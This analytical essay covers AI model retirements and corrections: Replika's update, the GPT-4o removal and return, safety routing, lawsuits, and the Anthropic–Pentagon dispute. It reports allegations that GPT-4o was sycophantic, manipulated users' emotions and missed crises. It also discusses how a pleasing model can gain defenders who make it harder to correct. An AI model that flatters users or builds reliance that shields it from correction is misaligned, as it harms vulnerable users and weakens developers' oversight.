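Ru (2026) argues in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that a record of the facts may not be enough to preserve a relationship. Suppose a system condenses its memory of a shared experience to "the user likes to be comforted". It keeps the fact but loses how the user and the AI arrived at that way of comforting. Ru writes mainly about robots that people may one day live with for years, and presents the theory as conjectures that still need testing.

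The same quasi-rent calculation applies to users. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a companion app that is worth $40 a month to them, and a new companion from another company, at the same price, would be worth only $25. The quasi-rent is the $15 difference. The company could raise its price to almost $35, or make the companion almost $15 a month less valuable to this user, and the user would still do better by staying. Attachment therefore makes a correction more painful, but also makes the user less likely to leave because of it.

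### Replika's change and partial reversal

Companion apps ran into this problem before general chatbots did. Luka's app Replika sold subscriptions for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, which let users have their companion act as a partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that had joined in before now answered "let's change the subject".

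*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how users reacted to the update. Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

Luka had in effect divided its customers by whether they had invested in the old behaviour. Existing customers could have it back, while new customers, who had never got used to it, got the changed app. If the only fault was that minors could reach sexual content, the age checks may have been enough, and Luka did not need to remove the feature for adults. If the behaviour itself was the fault, Luka restored it for the people most accustomed to it.

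To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, the number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and the number of negative posts from 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321 in total, and posts with phrases linked to mental health problems from 4 to 63. Negativity did not rise in the same way in early 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the most likely cause. The software that labelled the posts was only a rough guide to what users felt. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

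The researchers then ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. If the company also let users return to the earlier version, the average for a cold companion fell only to 39. The same offer raised the average for an unchanged companion from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

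Improvements could also hurt users. In another experiment, users who imagined a companion with better language skills gave an average rating of 21, compared with 14 for no change. The average was 40 if the upgrade also let the companion be "in love" with hundreds of other people at once. These updates were imagined, but a review of the research, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describes a survey of users soon after the real Replika change. Those who felt that their companion's identity had changed also reported more mourning and worse mental health.

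### Soulmate and whether a companion can move

Jaime Banks studied written answers from 58 users of Soulmate, another companion app, around the time it shut down. According to a summary of her work in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), users often described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

According to Lai's account of the same study, how users coped depended on what they thought the companion was. People who saw it as a persona that could exist apart from the app might try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while people who saw it as part of the app grieved for something they could not get back. The quasi-rent therefore depends partly on the user's beliefs. In the $40 companion example, a user who thinks the companion can move might value a recreated one at $35 instead of $25, and would then stand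 to lose only $5 a month.

Do and colleagues later compared 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, again using Reddit posts. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feelings and grief rose immediately after these events. Several kinds of distress rose more when the company removed or severely restricted the features through which users kept up the relationship. If a change left the companion available, the researchers included it only if they found a documented negative reaction, so the sample probably exaggerates how much a typical change hurts.

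Safety measures can cause the same distress. In October 2025 the companion platform Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Researchers later found that some users were highly distressed at losing access.

### How grief differs from a lost asset

Hold-up theory fits these users' position in some respects. They have sunk investments that the company can put at risk, and a larger investment makes the loss worse. De Freitas and colleagues found that when people felt their AI companion had become someone else, those whose subscriptions showed greater commitment mourned it more.

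The theory also assumes that money can replace what an investor loses. The owner of a printing press who receives full compensation for a lost quasi-rent is no worse off, but money can't make up for grief in the same way. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing several things for good. On average, the users expected to be as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app, at 75 out of 100 for both. But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other product in the survey. The average for mourning was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

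Few campaigners for GPT-4o asked for money. Of the 27,560 posts Wu counted with an explicit demand, only 311 (1.1%) sought compensation or another specific remedy for users' losses. This is weak evidence about how much users lost, since people who still hoped to get the model back had little reason to ask for payment instead.

A developer can therefore pay an operator to rewrite its software, but it has no equivalent settlement for a grieving user. It can offer the user a warning, more time or the return of the old model, though the old model may bring back the fault. Companies have done little to prepare for such losses. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users get no closure when a companion changes or is shut down, and no platform has designed a deliberate ending.

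Grief also doesn't show that the relationship was good for the person. Someone can mourn an AI companion that encouraged them to withdraw from their friends. Their distress counts against the correction, but they may also benefit from it more than anyone else.

### Three studies of the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Most research on GPT-4o's users relies on posts protesting its removal from ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Lai and Naito, 2025) covers the first days of the protest in August 2025, while Wu covers eight months.

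| Study | Posts | Period | Who coded the posts | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | 6–14 August 2025 | Two researchers | 27% |
| Naito | 76 in English, 74 in Japanese | 8–9 August 2025 | The author and a language model | 38% in English, 78% in Japanese |
| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages | August 2025 to March 2026 | A language model | 37% of posts that gave a reason for keeping the model |

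The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study defined attachment differently. In Lai's sample, about 13% of posts showed that the writer depended on the model for work, 27% showed attachment and 6.3% showed both. Around a third of the posts showed at least one of these, and more than half fitted none of the study's ten categories. Even within the campaign, most posts did not describe the model as a friend or companion.

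The link that Lai found between lost choice and talk of rights came mainly from the most strongly worded posts. Rights-based protest appeared in about 15% of posts that complained mildly or not at all about losing a choice, and rose to 51.6% among those with coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". The higher figure represents only 16 of 31 posts. Some link was to be expected, because Lai identified both kinds of language from word lists, and a complaint about being forced is already close to a claim about rights. Language of grief and betrayal showed no such rise. This suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model caused resentment separate from attachment, and a company can change how it makes a correction more easily than how people feel about a model.

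Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and coded them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the model in dispute. The most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust or the continuity of a relationship, which appeared in 37% of the posts that gave a reason. Personal support or a history of working together appeared in 11%.

One of Wu's results, unlike most evidence from retirements, concerns correction directly. In 21% of the posts that made an explicit demand, users asked OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, including routing and safety mechanisms. So some campaigners opposed safety measures on a model they could still use. The category also includes complaints about other changes to the system, so the figure doesn't show exactly how many people opposed a correction.

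Wu's coding needs more checking. So far, Wu has compared the labels for reasons on 200 posts with those of five language models and one human reader. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the reader and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, which is moderate to good. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the labels for demands or subjects, so the finding that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives is provisional.

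In Naito's much smaller sample, 58 of the 74 Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships, but could not test that explanation with this sample. Over 90% of the posts came from X, and Naito assigned ambiguous posts to whichever category was more emotional, which may have inflated the attachment counts in both languages.

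Naito also argues that attachment shortens the time in which a developer or regulator can change a model's behaviour. Once many people treat the model as a companion, they may experience even a safety update as the removal of someone close to them. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which change becomes harder because of users' feelings instead of machinery or software. Replika's partial reversal fits the argument. But the posts Naito analysed all come from two days, so they cannot show resistance growing over time. To test for that growth, researchers would need to measure attachment repeatedly after a model's release and compare users' responses to earlier and later changes.

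### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote the user's side of 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and gave the same messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran each conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10, using criteria designed by a clinical psychologist.

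| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115), but those in crisis recognition and avoiding unsafe advice were statistically significant. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.6 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o.

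Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed warmer because its replies varied more, and people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average. Their results only partly support this, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, yet users were never as devoted to it. Their explanation is that GPT-4o was the model people actually talked to, which is reasonable but untested.

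The study has other weaknesses. No human expert checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to tell them apart. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not prove the campaigners wrong, because it compares the models without any shared history with the user. Two models can be equally empathetic towards a stranger and still differ greatly in value to someone who has confided in one of them for a year.

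The results on crises matter more for correction. Most conversations contain no emergency, so a user could talk to GPT-4o for months without learning that it sometimes failed to detect one, and a person in crisis would find it hard to judge whether the model had detected it. If the scores are right, people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support were campaigning to keep a model that was less likely to detect when they were in danger.

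### What posts by campaigners cannot show

Posts about a model's removal cannot show on their own how many users were attached to it, because people who join a campaign differ from those who don't. Suppose a model has a million users and 2% are attached to it. If 10% of the attached users and 0.1% of everyone else post about its removal, 2,000 of the 2,980 people who post will be attached, or about two-thirds. The same 2,000 people could come from a population in which 20% were attached and only 1% of those posted.

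The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each, so counting posts instead of people adds to the problem. People the model had harmed were also unlikely to post under a slogan for keeping it.

By contrast, 84.4% of the 625 active ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) said that productivity was their most frequent use. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But even if only 1% of 500 million ChatGPT users were attached to a model, changing it would still affect five million attached users.

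Zhao and colleagues asked some participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They had agreed to stop and knew the break was temporary, so the experiment does not show how an attached user would respond to a permanent loss. It does suggest that most users would not become lonelier if a chatbot were briefly unavailable.

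A developer could estimate the number of attached users much better than outside researchers can. Naito suggests looking at sustained daily use, repeated returns to a model after a retirement notice, and voluntary surveys about what people would miss. Outsiders could run the surveys, but only the developer has the usage records.

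## GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, it agreed to restore the model within about a day after users protested. In February 2026, it went ahead with the removal even though more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against it. The campaigners wanted much the same thing both times, but they had far less leverage by February.

### Removal and return in August 2025

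On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in the new model. Operators were unaffected because GPT-4o stayed in the API.

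Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of angry users. Some had lost a way of working, or suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic model selection was sending them to cheaper models. Others felt the change as a personal loss. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user called the change a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

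By midday on 8 August, Altman had promised to restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025) much the same in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

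After the protest, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and GPT-5 remained the default. Free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o now had to pay at least $20 a month to keep using it. If OpenAI had planned this, it would have been close to hold-up, since the company would have been charging people for access to something they had already invested in. There is no sign that it did, and Platformer wrote that Altman seemed surprised by the backlash.

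### The routing dispute

OpenAI soon limited what the restored model could answer. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its router would override the user's choice of model in sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress.

Later that month, GPT-4o users noticed that some replies were coming from a different model. Turley responded that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this description covered much more than acute distress.

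A router with such a broad scope will usually switch many people who are in no danger. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages come from someone in crisis, and the router catches 90 of them. If it also switches 2% of the other messages, that is another 1,998, so about 96% of the switched messages come from people who are not in crisis. OpenAI might reasonably accept that to reach the other 4%, but most people who notice the router will experience it only as an interruption.

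Subscribers objected that they were paying to choose a model. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, they could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched models. One complained of "silent overrides". A new petition asked OpenAI to stop substituting other models for GPT-4o, but the company kept the router, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

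Users had therefore won back the option to select GPT-4o but had no control over when it answered. For OpenAI, routing was an easier correction to defend than removal. It applied to the conversations that worried the company most and left subscribers with GPT-4o for the rest, so they had less reason to cancel.

### The case against the model

The allegations against GPT-4o went well beyond the April 2025 update that OpenAI rolled back. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima reports that the restored March version was still sycophantic. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

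Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits were filed together in November. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. In early February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. One mother whose adult child died by suicide alleges that GPT-4o coached them towards it. The lawsuits alone do not establish that the model caused a death.

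The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. That number is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. To compare models fairly, researchers would need to know how many people used each one, for how long, and how vulnerable they were.

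### The case for keeping it

Some users said the same model had saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. His account, like the lawsuits' allegations, cannot show what would have happened with a different model, but it is evidence of the kind of benefit users feared losing. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed for *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

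Users also had objections unrelated to attachment. They had built creative and professional routines around the model, paid for a choice of models, and received no warning in August. Platformer argued that AI companies should give people at least several months to switch, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception would be hard to apply to GPT-4o because the alleged harms were grave for the people involved but arose in a small share of conversations.

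Questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others at a live question-and-answer session with Altman in late October. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

### OpenAI's reasons for the retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with Altman's "plenty" of notice. GPT-5, which left on the same day, had received about three months' notice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

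OpenAI said in the notice that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation and preferred the model's warmth. It said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The notice did not list safety as a reason for the retirement.

People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings they were withdrawing GPT-4o partly because they had found it difficult to contain its potential for harm and wanted users on safer models. Lawyers suing the company credited their lawsuits with the withdrawal. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) also attributes the retirement to harm, but it is an AI-generated summary that adds little to the *Journal*'s reporting.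 Most likely, low usage and safety both mattered, and OpenAI publicly emphasised low usage.

OpenAI's public argument was weaker because it relied on low usage rather than safety. Campaigners could reply that they still used the model, whereas they would have needed evidence about safety to answer a safety argument. But a detailed public statement that GPT-4o was dangerous might have helped the people suing OpenAI, so the company had a reason to say less, whether or not it acted on it.

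### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o. Only users paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select the model from a sub-menu for each new chat. The share among people who could choose it was therefore higher. It would be 2% if 5% of all users had a suitable subscription, or 1% if 10% did.

The number of GPT-4o users is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1% of which is 100,000 people. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT, and 0.1% of that would be more than 800,000. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o only on some days. If each user chose it two days a week, 100,000 daily users would mean 350,000 different people over the week.

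At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a year and 800,000 would pay $192 million. OpenAI risked losing only part of this revenue, because many subscribers would keep their subscriptions without GPT-4o.

A petition launched on 2 February objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. OpenAI's choice of default and limits on access did help to make the number of GPT-4o users small. The figure is useful for estimating how many people the retirement would affect directly, but it is a much weaker guide to how many would have picked GPT-4o if all users had been offered it, or to how much the model mattered to those who did pick it.

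### Why the campaign won in August and lost in February

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 15 days |
| People affected | Everyone who used the default model | Mainly subscribers who had selected GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's substitute | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Use of GPT-4o | Default until the day of removal | 0.1% of users a day |
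| Lawsuits | First families sued that month | Judge had consolidated 13 cases |

In August, people attached to GPT-4o protested alongside people with other complaints about GPT-5, including professionals who disliked its automatic model selection. OpenAI could not easily tell how many would cancel their subscriptions. Restoring GPT-4o was also a cheap way to calm the protesters, since the company was still running the model for operators.

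After the reversal, OpenAI had six months to reduce the campaign's leverage. People who had mainly wanted time could finish moving their work, and some who missed the old model's warmth could get enough of it from GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The remaining users were probably more devoted on average, but there were fewer of them. Gizmochina (2026) reported that some threatened to cancel and a few did, including one who wrote "No 4o, no money."

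Keeping the model had also become riskier because, after Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance if another user came to harm. Further lawsuits could cost much more than the subscribers' fees brought in.

These conditions all changed at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which was decisive. The evidence is strongest for the substitutes and the fall in usage, because OpenAI cited both. The campaign to keep GPT-4o failed, but it may still have achieved something, since OpenAI made the successor models warmer in response. If that warmth encouraged the same reliance on the newer models, it also weakened the correction.

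### The 190 days between removal and retirement

GPT-4o finally left ordinary ChatGPT conversations 190 days after its first removal. OpenAI had presented the August removal as a simplification, and one of its aims for GPT-5 was to spare people from choosing among confusingly named models. Users' protest delayed this product change, which would also have taken a faulty model out of use, so the 190 days are not simply the time by which users delayed a safety correction.

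No one can calculate the harm done in that time from the dates alone. The relevant harm is what people suffered with GPT-4o beyond what they would have suffered with its replacement. Estimating it would require knowing how many vulnerable people kept using GPT-4o, how often it harmed them, and how often GPT-5 would have done so. Usage fell during the period, and from late September the router was sending some of the riskiest messages to other models. Lawsuits filed in those months may also concern earlier conversations.

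Removing GPT-4o suddenly and permanently in August could also have harmed some users, who might have coped badly with the loss. The extra months gave them time to prepare. The delay may have done more harm than good, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### The later withdrawals and the request for the weights

Organisations kept access for 49 days longer than ordinary subscribers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up with a customer's own instructions. The extension may reflect these customers' greater bargaining power, or the work of replacing tools that many employees shared.

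Some users tried to rebuild their companion through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI also removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version used in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024. Users could recreate their instructions and paste in old conversations, but they would not get back quite the same model.

On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The main petition grew slowly, from more than 22,000 signatures in mid-February to 23,930 by 11 October.

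As the chance of another reversal faded, campaigners asked OpenAI to release the model's weights so that others could run it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group requested the March 2025 version under a permissive licence. The coalition argued that OpenAI's 2024 safety report had rated the model low-risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. It also asked OpenAI to promise at least not to delete the weights if it would not release them. On 7 October a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed a general policy of releasing retired models, without their training data or methods. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not responded.

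Releasing the weights would free users from OpenAI's control, since no company could withdraw the model. It would also make correction almost impossible, because OpenAI could not add a router, retrain the copies or shut them down if it discovered a new danger. The ratings the coalition cited do not address this concern, because none of the three categories covers flattery or emotional reliance. The coalition also requested the March version, which the *Journal* described as still sycophantic.

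A promise to preserve the weights privately would avoid that problem. Anthropic made one in November 2025, covering all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Such a promise makes it possible to bring back a retired model later, but doesn't give users access to it in the meantime.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's later retirements also drew complaints, but none has repeated the reversal of August 2025.

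| Model | Announced or first reported | Date of removal from ChatGPT | Effect of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Restored for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | No delay |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | No delay recorded |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | No delay reported |
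| GPT-5.6 | 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | No delay reported so far |

Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* predicted that some users would take the loss of GPT-4.5 badly, partly because they were attached to its personality. GPT-4.5 was available only to subscribers, as GPT-4o had been in its last months. OpenAI gave them 30 days' notice, and its release notes up to August record no postponement.

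The announcement of GPT-5.5's retirement drew many comments, according to 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), another Chinese report. OpenAI retired the model for individual subscriptions, business plans and its programming tool, Codex, all on the same day, and did not offer it as an optional extra.

Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) describes similar protests over GPT-5.6. The removal date has not yet arrived, so OpenAI could still reverse the decision. These users also have a complaint about notice, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said in November that the arrival of GPT-6 would not retire older models they could select. The retirement accompanies GPT-6.2, so OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself, but a subscriber could easily have taken the statement as reassurance.

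OpenAI seems to have learned to announce a retirement date and keep to it. Warning users removes one of the grievances that made the August protest so broad, but the notice is still short compared with the six months that OpenAI normally promises operators for its main models.

### Whether a pleasing model recruits its own defenders

A model that pleases its users may gain defenders who make it harder to correct. Ordinary training and product decisions can produce this effect without the developer planning it or the model wanting to survive.

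According to people involved in GPT-4o's training, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences. If people tend to prefer the answer that agrees with them, this training makes the model more agreeable. People then use it more, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep it. OpenAI staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. When the company later decides that the model is too agreeable, the users who enjoyed that quality are the most likely to object.

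The April 2025 update fits the first part of this process. OpenAI launched it because test users liked it, but withdrew it before it could gain many defenders. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from GPT-4o as a whole, and users may have defended that model for other reasons. It had long been the default, it was useful, and OpenAI had removed it without warning.

People can also become attached to models that are not notably sycophantic. In August 2025, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and some mourned the distinctive voice of Claude 3 Sonnet. A model that people dislike loses most of its users before anyone proposes to retire it, so protests will nearly always concern models that somebody liked. The fact that people defend a model is therefore poor evidence that it manipulated them.

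A better test would compare two versions that people had used for equally long and found equally useful, but that differed in how readily they agreed with users. If users resisted the removal of the more agreeable version more strongly, that would support the claim. A developer could test this on a small scale by giving each version to a different group of users for several months and then announcing a change to both. The developer would have to limit the more agreeable version to low-risk subjects, because the test would deliberately expose people to the suspected fault.

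## Large customers and governments that depend on a model

A large customer can bargain with a developer on its own, whereas GPT-4o's users could put pressure on OpenAI only by acting together. It can often negotiate its own contract instead of accepting the standard terms of service, and the developer has much more to lose if the customer leaves. Large customers also tend to build more around the model, so they too have more to lose by leaving.

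### Dependence on both sides

The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Both sides invested heavily in the relationship, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it Top Secret clearance. Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025, the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

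A developer has less control over this kind of deployment than over a public chatbot. The court found that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model, and the department decides whether to install it. This protects the department from a sudden change like the removal of GPT-4o, but it also means Anthropic could not correct a serious fault without the department's approval.

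How much leverage each side has depends on what it would lose if talks failed. Suppose an agency needs 12 months to replace a model, and each month without one costs it $30 million. The developer would lose $100 million in profit if the agency left, or $2.1 billion if the agency could also stop its contractors from buying the model. If the two sides split the gains from agreement equally, the side with more to lose has to make a concession:

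| What happens if talks fail | Agency loses ($ million) | Developer loses ($ million) | Value of the concession ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service stops at once | 360 | 100 | Agency concedes 130 |
| Service continues until a replacement is ready | 0 | 100 | Developer concedes 50 |
| Service continues for six months, and contractors must stop buying | 180 | 2,100 | Developer concedes 960 |

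In every row, the agency needs 12 months to replace the model. That delay gives the developer leverage only if the developer can stop supplying the model before the agency has another.

### A fault to one side and a safeguard to the other

Anthropic's contract terms for military use were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

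The department regarded the restrictions as a fault in the product. It held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

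Anthropic regarded the restrictions as a safeguard against faults in the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether removing the restrictions would correct the system or undo a correction.

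Testing how often a model misidentifies a target could settle part of this disagreement, but not who should decide what error rate is acceptable or whether a lawful form of surveillance is also legitimate.

### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

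Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of Defense and others. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

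Even so, talks continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The next day the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, as he had announced. They also told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to ask Anthropic about the risks of staying with it, and one partner to switch to a rival for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

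### How long replacement took

Estimates of the replacement time varied widely because they measured different things. Someone close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside secure military networks, said that swapping one model for another was simple. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that the slow part was everything built around the model. Staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval.

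Before the ban, sources quoted in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* expected the military to need three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The article also reported that the military had used Claude to support operations during the conflict with Iran.

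Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to remove Claude, and its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. But Claude was not deeply embedded everywhere. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot on top of existing software, and that it could not launch a weapon.

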